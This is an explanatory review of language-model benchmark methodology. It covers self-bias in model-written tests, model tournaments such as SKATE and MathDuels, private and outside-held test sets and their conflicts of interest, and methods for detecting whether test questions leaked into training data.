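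Most of the reduction in self-bias came from merging tests written by different models. In mathematics, the pooling, rewording and rechecking reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests brought it down to 0.022, and the weighting to 0.014. In a merged test, each model wrote only a fraction of the questions it faces, so its advantage on them affects its score less. The answer keys improved much less. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of the reference answers were right before the treatment and 89.2% after it, so a test with almost no self-bias can still have wrong answers to about one question in ten.

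### A study that found no self-bias

Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024), in *ProMQA*, looked for self-bias and did not find it. Their benchmark has 401 questions about videos of people cooking from a recipe, such as whether the cook has missed a step. GPT-4o wrote the candidates from written descriptions of what happened in the video. People then checked the questions, corrected the answers and kept about 80% of the 500 candidates. To check for bias, the researchers also had Gemini 1.5 Pro write questions, and a person graded the answers:

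| Tested model | On GPT-4o's questions | On Gemini's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

Both models did worse on their own questions than on each other's. GPT-4o led Gemini by 9 points on the test GPT-4o had written and by 24 points on Gemini's, the opposite of what self-bias would produce. But the samples were small. The scores and the share of questions that passed review are consistent with totals of 57 and 55 questions, so a few different answers could have changed the pattern.

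ProMQA may not really contradict the other two studies. Its reviewers checked the reference answers, which removes the largest cause of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. A person graded the answers, so no model could favour its own style. The questions were in English, where the translation study found little self-bias. The models also wrote the questions from text but had to answer them from video, which Hasegawa and colleagues suggest as an explanation. A model that misses the cook adding sugar gains nothing from having worded the question. If these explanations are right, human checking and a separate grader would make many self-written tests usable, but nobody has tested that by adding the safeguards one at a time to the same test.

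### Can a self-written test reveal what its author lacks?

Bias aside, such a test is arguably useless for finding a model's limits. A model can write questions only about subjects on which its training gave it at least some information, and it can supply a correct reference answer only if it can solve the question. Every sound question on the test is therefore one that the model can already solve.

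A model can write many problems that it could not solve, because building a problem can be easier than solving it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quicker than finding the two factors of 8,051. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them quickly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time. The model knows the reference answer because it chose the primes first. For some problems, the model doesn't need to know the answer. It can write a short program and ask what it prints, and the tester can find out by running it. In formal mathematics, a model can pose a theorem that it cannot prove, because a proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject any proof.

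An author can also have material that the test-taker lacks, as in ProMQA and the microscopy benchmark SPM-Bench.

The claim about what a model can ask is harder to rebut. A model trained on no Bemba proverbs will not write a question about one. In the translation study, all three models used a narrower vocabulary than the human-written texts, so their tests probably left out many of the words they would have had trouble translating. Problems with easily checked answers also cover only some of what people want to know. For example, running a program is enough to check what it prints, but no program can check whether legal advice is sound. A self-written test can therefore show the limits of a model's reasoning in subjects where answers can be reliably checked, but it is a poor way to find gaps in the model's knowledge.

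### Tournaments in which every model writes and answers

Having other models write questions too helps with those gaps, since one model may ask about something another doesn't know. The idea dates back to at least 1535, when the Venetian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

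Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, ran a contest of this kind between six models. In each of 50 rounds, every model wrote a short program, and the question was what the program would print. Each model had three attempts to produce a valid question. The program had to run without an error, and the model had to supply nine different wrong answers. The question also had to differ enough from the model's earlier ones, according to a program that measures similarity of meaning, so that a model could not keep testing the same weakness. All six models, including the one that wrote it, then answered the question in multiple-choice form several times with shuffled options, because the choice and order of the options can change a model's answer.

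The correct answer came from running the program, so a model could not gain from a wrong answer key. It could still choose questions that suited it, and the instructions encouraged this by telling models they would earn points for valid questions and correct answers. Gould and colleagues report that when they kept only questions that the model that wrote them could usually answer, models tended to do best on their own questions. Part of this result follows from the filter, which removes questions that the model that wrote them fails but keeps those that its rivals fail. Humanity's Last Exam has the same selection effect, but here it favours the model that wrote the question. Haiku 3.5 wrote no questions that it could answer well enough to pass the filter.

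The ranking included each model's answers to its own questions, which were about a sixth of the total if all six models wrote the same number. Four of the six were Anthropic's Claude models, which may have had a further advantage on one another's questions, but the experiment did not measure this.

In their most useful experiment, Gould and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 the questions from a game between the four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Claude Haiku). The questions clearly separated the two Sonnets, and the order hardly changed when the Sonnets joined the game and wrote questions too. This is direct evidence that models can write a test that measures abilities beyond their own, at least if a computer supplies the answers. The researchers describe the agreement with other benchmarks as moderate to strong, but a correlation among six models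 could easily be due to chance. They also note that a model allowed to run code can solve every question trivially, which rules out this version of the game for most current AI agents. And if all the models share a blind spot, none of them may write questions about it.

In The Token Games, a 2026 tournament, one model writes a small program that returns "true" or "false", and its opponent has to find an input that makes it return "true". These puzzles are easier to check than to solve, since checking a solution only requires running the program. The ranking of ten leading models closely matched their rankings on existing benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, although the models found it hard to write good puzzles.

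*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) moved the contest to advanced mathematics. Nineteen models each wrote 30 problems across six fields, with a single number or formula as the answer. Each model first wrote itself instructions for making a hard problem, then wrote the problem, then made it harder. Every other model tried to solve it. A model's own problems were left out of its score as a solver, which removed the most obvious source of self-bias.

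If at least one solver disagreed with the author's answer, GPT-5.4 acted as verifier. It threw out problems without a unique answer and otherwise chose the correct answer from those submitted. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems, which left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts. To rate the solvers, the researchers used the Rasch model, a standard method from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

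where s is the solver's ability and d the problem's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. The method matters here because each entrant skips a different set of problems. The author of the hardest set would otherwise get a better score simply by not having to face it.

In MathDuels, a model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and the final rating gives equal weight to writing and solving. This creates an incentive to write problems that look hard only because the author's answer is wrong. The verifier's corrected answer removes most of the benefit. Credit for a problem the author got wrong is also capped at the author's average credit for the problems it got right. These problems still count in the test, so it includes questions that their own authors answered incorrectly.

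| Entrant | Rating as solver | Rating as author | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |

Gemini ranks first only when authorship is counted, and the margins of error for the top two models overlap. For someone who wants a model to solve problems, the solver rating is more relevant, and GPT-5.4 leads on it. A model's two ratings can differ widely. Grok 4.20 has a respectable rating as a solver but the lowest as an author.

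Every solver succeeded on the same 39% or so of the problems, so those problems did not help distinguish the solvers. The hardest problems were often short counting questions. One entrant asked how many ways the corners of a 12-sided figure could be coloured under certain restrictions, and 11 entrants solved it, while 17 solved a much more technical topology problem by the same entrant. Xu, Jin and colleagues also report that stronger newcomers make the contest harder. They found that at least one of the previous top three solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems from the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those from the other entrants. However, they base the larger figure on 275 problems, and two entrants with 30 problems each could have written only 60.

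The verifier is a weaker point, because GPT-5.4 was also a contestant and judged disputes about its own problems and answers. The researchers repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and they chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but Gemini was also a contestant, and the comparison would miss errors that both models share. The verifier also would not check a problem if every solver agreed with the author's wrong answer.

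Leaving out a model's own problems still leaves some self-written questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each entered twice, at high and low effort, and each version answered the other's problems even though both have the same weights. The effect is probably small, since those 30 problems are less than 6% of what each version had to solve. Models from the same family, such as Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, also answered each other's problems.

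A tournament also increases the risk of indirect leaking. Each provider that hosts a contestant receives nearly every problem in the pool, and the verifier's provider also receives the proposed answers. Using new problems in each round would protect later contests, but every earlier contestant would have to play again to keep the ratings comparable.

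## Questions held and sent by outside parties

An outside party can avoid the exposure that comes with a tournament by keeping the questions to itself and sending them only when it tests a system. In the titration example, the testing institute would then hold the 150 chemistry questions, send them to the provider's model itself, and collect the answers.

An outside test can be independent or secret without being both. The organization that holds a test is independent of a provider if it gains nothing from the provider's score and the provider has no say over the questions or what the organization publishes. A test is secret from a provider if nobody who trains the provider's models can read the questions or answers. Academics at Stanford run HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, and publish almost all of its prompts, so HELM is independent of the companies it ranks but not secret from them. If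 a software firm tests its own model on its own unpublished code, the test is secret from its rivals but not independent. A test can also be secret from some providers but not from one that has the file.

### The case for private test sets

Supporters of private test sets argue that providers cannot collect unpublished questions, and that sending a question to a model does not expose it to the people who will train the next one. They also say that the holder has no stake in the result, so it has no reason to leak questions or pick ones that suit a particular system, and that secrecy keeps scores meaningful for longer than on a public test.

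The claim about collection is the least doubtful. A crawler cannot copy a file that is not online, so keeping the questions secret keeps their exact wording out of the web text that providers collect. A system could still have learned the material from other sources, such as the published laboratory manual behind the titration problem.

### What happens to a question after the holder sends it

The best count of how much test material has reached a provider through use of its models covers ChatGPT's first year. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but the company said it did not train on what they sent through its programming interface, or API. The reviewers therefore checked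 whether each team had used the website or the API.

In 90 of 212 relevant papers (42%), research teams used the ChatGPT website, entering about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets in total. Most of these papers date from before March 2023, when OpenAI first offered ChatGPT's models through the API, but some teams kept using the website for months afterwards, often because it was free. Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the teams had opted out of having their data used for training. Several teams also entered the reference answers, either as worked examples in the prompt or to have ChatGPT grade other systems.

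Only 5.6% of the 4.7 million samples, or roughly 260,000, came from portions that the papers identified as test or development sets. About 94% came from datasets that the papers used whole, without separating test questions from training examples. The total is an estimate and may be too high, because the reviewers assumed that a paper had used the entire dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. But it also leaves out the questions researchers type in while trying out prompts, which they seldom report.

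The review by Balloccu and colleagues shows what OpenAI was allowed to train on, not what it did train on. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the review's 4.7 million samples as material that the models saw during training.

They did give reasons to think such training would matter. An earlier experiment found that a model improves on a task after training on text from the same field with instructions attached, even without the answers. A researcher's prompt contains both the text and the instructions. Another study found that, after an update, ChatGPT did better on benchmarks that people had already given it, though the update may simply have improved the model in general. A provider would also have trouble finding test questions to remove from its logs, because researchers add instructions to them and sometimes change the wording.

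Providers continued to treat chat and API traffic differently after those models. Going into 2026, OpenAI could train on consumer chats and Google on Gemini app chats unless the user opted out, while Anthropic trained on consumer chats if the user's settings allowed it. All three said that they did not train on paid API traffic by default, though they could store it for a limited time to look for abuse, typically up to 30 days at OpenAI. However, Google could use text sent through its free API tier to improve its products, which a tester could easily overlook. Some business customers could arrange zero retention, under which the provider discards the text once the model has replied, except where, for example, the law requires keeping it.

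A provider's promise not to train on the institute's questions is weaker protection than a promise not to keep them. If the provider stores the titration problem for a month, it could still end up in a training set by mistake. Under zero retention the provider keeps no copy, but the institute cannot check that the text has been deleted. Terms also change, so it is worth saving the version in force on the day of the test. Sending a question through a paid API is much safer than pasting it into a free chatbot, but the institute still has to trust the provider to follow its terms.

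### Holders with a stake in the result

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This emerged only after Epoch AI announced the set in November 2024, when it seemed to be a good example of an independent private test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to all of them and to the solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

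Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

In a statement quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, and outsiders cannot check. But a company can gain from having the answers even if it doesn't train on them. It can run each candidate version of a model on the problems, study the failures and release the version that does best, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test their models.

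The holdout set limits this advantage but does not remove it. Epoch AI describes the set as unseen by OpenAI, but OpenAI does receive the problems under the published terms, and it could pay mathematicians to solve them. After a revision in June 2026, Epoch reported that FrontierMath had 338 problems, 12 of them public, and that OpenAI still had exclusive access to a subset. Epoch has since adopted a fairer rule for a separate collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page for that collection, anyone may pay for the programs that check proposed solutions, and no company can buy exclusive access.

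Scale AI ranks AI models and also sells training data to AI companies. Its SEAL leaderboards use private questions written by experts and exclude models that may already have been exposed to the questions through an API. But Truong and colleagues warn that the training data Scale sells may resemble the test tasks, which would help its customers even if no question leaked. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale was then ranking its largest investor's models against those of the investor's competitors. This gives Scale an interest in the results, though it does not prove that any ranking is biased.

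Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is the clearest known case of a holder exposing its own questions. Its private test, CursorBench, uses work that its engineers did with AI agents. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, then uses the request as the question and the code as the reference solution. Jain argued in March 2026 that using Cursor's internal code made it less likely that models had seen the tasks in training.

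This was reasonable for models from other companies. But Cursor was also training models, and in July it released Grok 4.5, built with SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase. Because the reference solutions are finished code, that copy may have contained some of them word for word. Cursor acknowledged that the model had an advantage on CursorBench, said its size was unclear, and left the score out of the announcement. However, a caption on a Cursor product page lists CursorBench among the model's results.

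Cursor deserves credit for disclosing the accident, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. It also said that it had removed the code from the data for future models and was preparing a larger update of the test. A later Cursor announcement reports a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1 for Grok 4.7, another joint model. The conflict of interest has grown, because SpaceX now controls both Cursor and Grok, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Epoch AI displays CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so their appearance there does not mean that anyone has checked them.

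### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

In a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, which seems to refute the claim that keeping questions secret keeps scores meaningful.

Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Each score is uncertain because a test has a limited number of questions, n. The standard error of the gap between them is

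SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

and the saturation index is

S = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]² )

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, SE is about 0.10 and the index is 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, a sample of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time, which would hide the difference. The index also describes each benchmark at a single moment, so it cannot show how fast any became saturated.

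The categories also depend heavily on a choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. Dividing by n would lower the index in the example from 0.86 to 0.05. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching to n left only 18% in the same category, though it mostly preserved their order.

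Even a much larger sample could not show whether secrecy prevents leaks, because a leak can move the index in either direction. If the questions in the example leak only to the provider of the best model, and that model's score rises from 90% to 98%, the index falls from 0.86 to 0.13. The benchmark then seems better at separating models, but only because one of them has seen the questions. If the questions leak to everyone and the top five models all score 97% or 98%, the index rises to about 0.96. It would rise in the same way if all five had mastered the subject without seeing the questions.

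Even a perfectly secret test will become saturated once models get good enough, and Akhtar and colleagues agree that this can be a sign of real progress. Providers may also adapt to a hidden test's format and subject without seeing any of its questions. The study gives some reason to doubt that a private test will keep separating the best models for longer than a public one, but no reason to think that private scores are as inflated as public ones.

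### Ways to limit exposure

Some outside parties divide their questions according to who will receive them. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI systems on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that require the system to work out a rule from a few examples. The second version, released in 2025, has public tasks for practice, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 fully private ones. The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models through their APIs, so the providers' computers receive them. It reserves the fully private tasks for a contest in which entrants submit programs that run without internet access.

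The strongest commercial models are never tested on the most secret tasks, because their providers do not hand over the models. The hidden-task scores that the foundation publishes for commercial models normally come from the semi-private tasks.

Scores can also reveal information about a hidden test. If a team can submit answers to a true-or-false test as often as it likes, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, until it has the complete key without reading a question. Holders can prevent this by limiting submissions or rounding the scores they report. The contests for the first ARC-AGI reused the same 100 private tasks over several years, so each reported score gave entrants a little more information about them.

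Using each question in only one round of testing avoids most of these problems. If the institute tests 20 models on the same day with the same 150 questions and then retires the questions, it does not matter much who has logged them. Testing the models one at a time, with a fresh set for each, would take 3,000 questions. Single use also makes scores harder to compare. A model that scores 75% in June may not be better than one that scored 70% in March, because the June questions may have been easier. The institute would have to retest the older model on the June questions, if its provider still offers it.

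Secrecy lets the holder cheat, for example by dropping the questions that a favoured model got wrong. A hash can prevent this. The institute runs its file of questions and answers through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing 18.6 mL to 18.7 mL in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The institute should first add some random characters to the file, because an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a very short file and confirm the guess by hashing it. The institute publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards, so anyone can run the function again and check that the strings match. A match proves that nobody changed the file in between, but the institute could still have shown it to a provider before the test.

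The holder can avoid sending questions to the provider if the provider lets the model be tested elsewhere. The provider would give a neutral body a sealed copy of the model, and the body would run the test on its own machines with no outside connection. Providers are reluctant to do this because a copy of the model's weights would be very valuable to a thief or competitor.

Confidential computing is meant to protect both the provider's weights and the institute's questions. Certain processors can set aside an area of memory that even the owner of the machine cannot read. The provider and the institute first agree on the program that will run the test. The processor then produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. Each side checks this statement before releasing the key to its own encrypted data. The program runs the test and releases only the results. Both sides still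 have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such processors. The largest models also need many processors, which makes the arrangement harder to secure.

Outside evaluators can also work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to match it. The questions would run on the company's machines, which protects them less well than neutral hardware. But an evaluator with enough access could check how long the company keeps the questions and whether they have appeared in its training data, which no outside test can do. The value of this arrangement will depend largely on whether evaluators get that access and may publish their findings without the company's consent.

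### What to publish and when

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions and reference answers, while publishing its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Part of their case for secrecy comes from economic theory. If people know that a reward depends on several measures but not how much each one counts, they have a reason to work on all of them. Similarly, a provider that doesn't know which chemistry problems will come up has a reason to improve its model's chemistry in general. This is an argument by analogy, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the assumptions of each economic model.

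Outside language modelling, examples of tests held by outside parties include the SAT and the face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The College Board publishes detailed specifications for the SAT and studies of how well scores predict college grades. An outsider can use these to judge the test without seeing its questions. Few AI benchmarks have anything similar, partly because it is not obvious which later outcome their scores should predict.

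NIST withholds its test images from the companies that make face-recognition software, often even after a test is over. It reports errors in detail, including differences between demographic groups, and has no commercial interest in which company scores best. NIST can keep its images secret because companies submit their software for it to run, so the example supports running tests on neutral hardware at least as much as it supports keeping questions private.

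The proposal is also unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues first classify the rules for marking and combining answers as content, which they say should be private, but later ask benchmark makers to publish the scoring criteria and explain how they derive scores. Outsiders need to know the marking rules. For example, the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs, and nobody could have learned this from a description of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

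PeerBench, the system that Wohnig and colleagues designed, would make the questions public too, but only after the test. They compare it to a proctored exam. People called validators write the questions, run the tests and check one another's work, and each of them deposits money that they can lose for misconduct. A round takes about a month:

1. Each validator writes a private set of questions with scoring rules and publishes a hash of it.
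2. The validator puts the questions to every registered model and publishes a hash of the answers. Only models released before the validators wrote the questions can take part.
3. A public source of random numbers picks some of the questions, and the validator reveals them with the models' answers.
4. Other validators compare these with the hashes, run the questions again and investigate large differences.
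5. At the end of the round, the validators publish everything, rate one another's questions and retire the whole set. Better-rated questions count for more in the final scores.

Random checks can be quite effective. If a validator has falsified the results for 10 of 100 questions and has to reveal 20 chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance that the 20 include at least one falsified result. Catching the fraud is harder, because models often give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch may not be fraud.

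Under the proposal by Truong and colleagues, outsiders rely on the holder's description of questions they may never see. PeerBench addresses this by eventually letting them read every question and look for mistakes or favouritism. But by then the scores will have been published, and people may have acted on them. Wohnig and colleagues suggest an exam board with members from several institutions, and published summaries of each test's topics and difficulty. This would help, but it would bring back some of the reliance on a central body that they want to avoid.

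They also claim more protection from leaks than their design provides. One of their principles is to run every model in a sealed environment, but in the prototype the validators send questions to the providers' own services. A provider could secretly answer with a different model from the one it registered. It could also log the questions, though this matters little if nobody uses them again. A validator could sell the questions to a provider before publishing the hash. Wohnig and colleagues expect comparisons between validators' scores to expose such a sale, but a model might do unusually well on one validator's questions because it is good at that topic. Validators also gain reputation when their ratings of other people's questions agree with the final rating, which gives them a reason to follow the majority even when they spot an error that others missed.

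The most practical objection is cost, because expert questions are expensive and PeerBench would discard its whole supply every month. Wohnig and colleagues suggest submission fees, public funding and hosting by an existing body such as NIST. They concede that some reuse may be necessary because good questions are hard to write. They leave the scoring system for future work; it has to combine results from many validators' tests and resist collusion. Truong and colleagues' approach is cheaper because a holder can reuse its questions, but they also recommend replacing the questions regularly.

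Some researchers would give up secrecy because it prevents others from repeating a test. They think benchmark makers should publish everything and deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. HELM publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring programs, so anyone can investigate why a model fails, which a single score from a private test cannot show. Wohnig and colleagues agree that open benchmarks are useful for this. They would keep open benchmarks for practice and use hidden questions for certified scores.

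Publishing the questions later only partly makes up for keeping them secret during the test. Once PeerBench has released a set, a researcher can correct a wrong reference answer and mark the stored outputs again. But the researcher cannot repeat the original test if the provider has withdrawn or changed the model, and a newer model may have been trained on the released questions.

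## How to find out whether a question reached the tested system

A holder can limit who sees a question, but some exposure will go unnoticed. Suppose a model scores surprisingly high on the institute's chemistry test. The institute then needs to know whether the model's training data included some of the questions, and how much that affected the score.

### What contamination does to a score

Let c be the share of the questions that the system knows from training, m its accuracy on those questions, and a its accuracy on the rest. Its score is

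score = (1 − c)a + cm

If a system answers 60% of unfamiliar questions (a) and 95% of leaked ones (m), and 20% of the test has leaked (c), it scores 48% + 19% = 67%. Contamination has added c(m − a), or 7 points. The gain is small if few questions leaked or if the system could have answered them anyway. If a were also 95%, the same leak would add nothing. The calculation assumes that the leaked questions are no easier than the others. If they are easier, that explains part of the gap between m and a.

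The institute sees only the 67% score. A clean system that solves 67% of the questions would get the same score, and so would one that has seen half the test and solves 39% of the rest. To tell these cases apart, a tester can estimate c by looking for questions the system has seen, or estimate a by setting questions it cannot have seen.

### Searching for the text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the question. A program cuts the question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words ("25.0 mL of an acetic acid solution takes", then "mL of an acetic acid solution takes 18.6") and looks for each run. A document that contains most of them is probably a copy. The search can falsely match stock phrases, and it can miss a question that someone has reworded or translated. It also requires access to the training data, so for most commercial models only the provider can do it.

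A German case from July 2026 shows the value of open data and the weakness of text matching. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained by a publicly funded consortium. Its training data included QA-base, a collection that was supposed to contain reworded versions of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. After the consortium published QA-base, outsiders who read it found reworded questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, in English and in machine-translated German. The developers checked and confirmed this.

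GPQA has no training portion, but its only set of questions carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face. The program that assembled QA-base chose its material by label, so it included the test questions. The same mistake brought in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, but the team had not reported scores on those benchmarks.

The developers followed the model's scores throughout training and did not notice the leak. During the stage that included QA-base, the score on GPQA's Diamond set rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores also rose in that stage, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science part of MMLU, so the GPQA rise looked ordinary. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the stage's data. Nobody trained a version without the leak, so its share of the 11-point rise is unknown.

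Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison and released a corrected QA-base. Their program now checks each benchmark against a list based on its original publication, which addresses the actual mistake. They also search the final training data for text that overlaps their tests. This search would probably have caught less of the GPQA material, because a reworded or translated question may have few word sequences in common with the original.

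Outsiders who cannot see the training data sometimes search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched for the start of nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. The rates for single subjects are much less certain because each is based on only nine questions, so the 66.7% for philosophy means six questions. A match also shows only that a question is on the web now, and the page may never have entered any model's training data.

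They estimate that the leaks added about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they did not measure this. They multiplied reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, which assumes that m exceeds a in the score formula by 40% of the reported score. For the professional subjects, they report 78% accuracy and flagged 12.7% of the questions, so this assumption would put accuracy on the flagged questions at about 105%.

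A holder can prepare for copying by adding a marker, often called a canary string, to every file. The marker is a long random sequence of characters that nobody would write by chance. A provider can use it to filter the files out of its training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, some text containing it was in the training data. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, used such a string, yet OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data.

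Markers fail easily. Someone who quotes a single titration problem in a blog post will omit the string, and a careless or dishonest provider can delete the string and keep the questions. A model may also have learned the string from an article about contamination that quoted it. Even when a marker correctly shows that a model saw test questions, it doesn't show which ones.

### Asking the model to fill in what is missing

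A tester who doesn't have the training data can give the model part of a question and see whether it supplies the rest. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* (2025) reports on such an experiment with MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero and its answer accuracy to 2%.

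The comparison with another model and with newer problems makes this strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. The headline goes further than this evidence, because solving a complete new problem is a different task from answering one with 40% of its text missing. Qwen2.5 could still solve some arithmetic problems that the researchers generated after its release, but it did worse as the problems became more complex.

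The result is more revealing if the tester cuts the question just before a detail that is hard to guess. If the chemist's question stops after "18.6 mL of", a model that has never seen it may well continue with "0.100 M sodium hydroxide", a common solution in textbooks, followed by a request for the acid's concentration. A cut just before "18.6" would be more revealing, because that number is nearly impossible to guess. A model may also fail to complete a question that did influence its answers, so a failure is weak evidence that the question never reached it.

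Reddy and Karmakar used a related method on the same 513 questions and six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. In one task, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. In the other, they removed a word from the question and asked for it. They flagged a question if the model reproduced at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word. This flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, and they concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of them.

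That conclusion is too strong because it rests on a comparison with random guessing. Random guessing would almost never find a missing word, but language models learn to predict words from context. For example, the gap in "25.0 mL of an acetic acid ___ takes 18.6 mL" is easy to fill. Hidden answer options can be just as easy to guess when the visible ones follow a pattern, such as "both true", "both false" and "only the first is true". Models reproduced a hidden option word for word in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence that they had seen the questions, but some of those options were probably guessable too. Running the same test on newly written questions would have shown how often models can guess a hidden option.

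Reddy and Karmakar found that DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or a word exactly but got at least half of the option's words in 76.6% of cases. A scoring fault seems a more likely explanation than the distinctive form of memory they propose. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a long text can contain half the words of almost any short option without matching it exactly. They also report that R1 answered only 29% of a separate sample of MMLU questions correctly, which is close to guessing, whereas DeepSeek reports about 91% on MMLU.

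The order of the answer options can also reveal whether a model has seen a question. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and a tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the question's text with the options in each order. If the model has not seen the question, the published order should be the most probable about one time in 24. In a test of 480 questions, that would be about 20 questions, so a count of 150 would be strong evidence of exposure.

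This calculation requires the model's probabilities for each piece of text, which many commercial services don't provide in full. It also goes wrong if the published order is a natural one, such as numbers running from smallest to largest or "none of the above" coming last. A simpler version is to shuffle the options and see whether accuracy falls. It needs only the model's answers, but accuracy can also fall because many models favour certain positions, such as the first option, whether or not they have seen the question.

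### Letting a model write past its answer

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues avoided the problem of guessable gaps by giving the model no part of the question they were looking for. They tested base models, which have been through pre-training only and continue whatever text they are given. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model tends to write another question in the same style, so testers normally stop it there. Qin and colleagues let it continue up to a length limit, then checked whether the extra questions came from the same benchmark's test set.

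Under their matching rule, a test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. For the programming problems in HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. The rule ignored differences in spacing and capitalization but did not allow rewording. It also excluded the question being asked and the solved examples.

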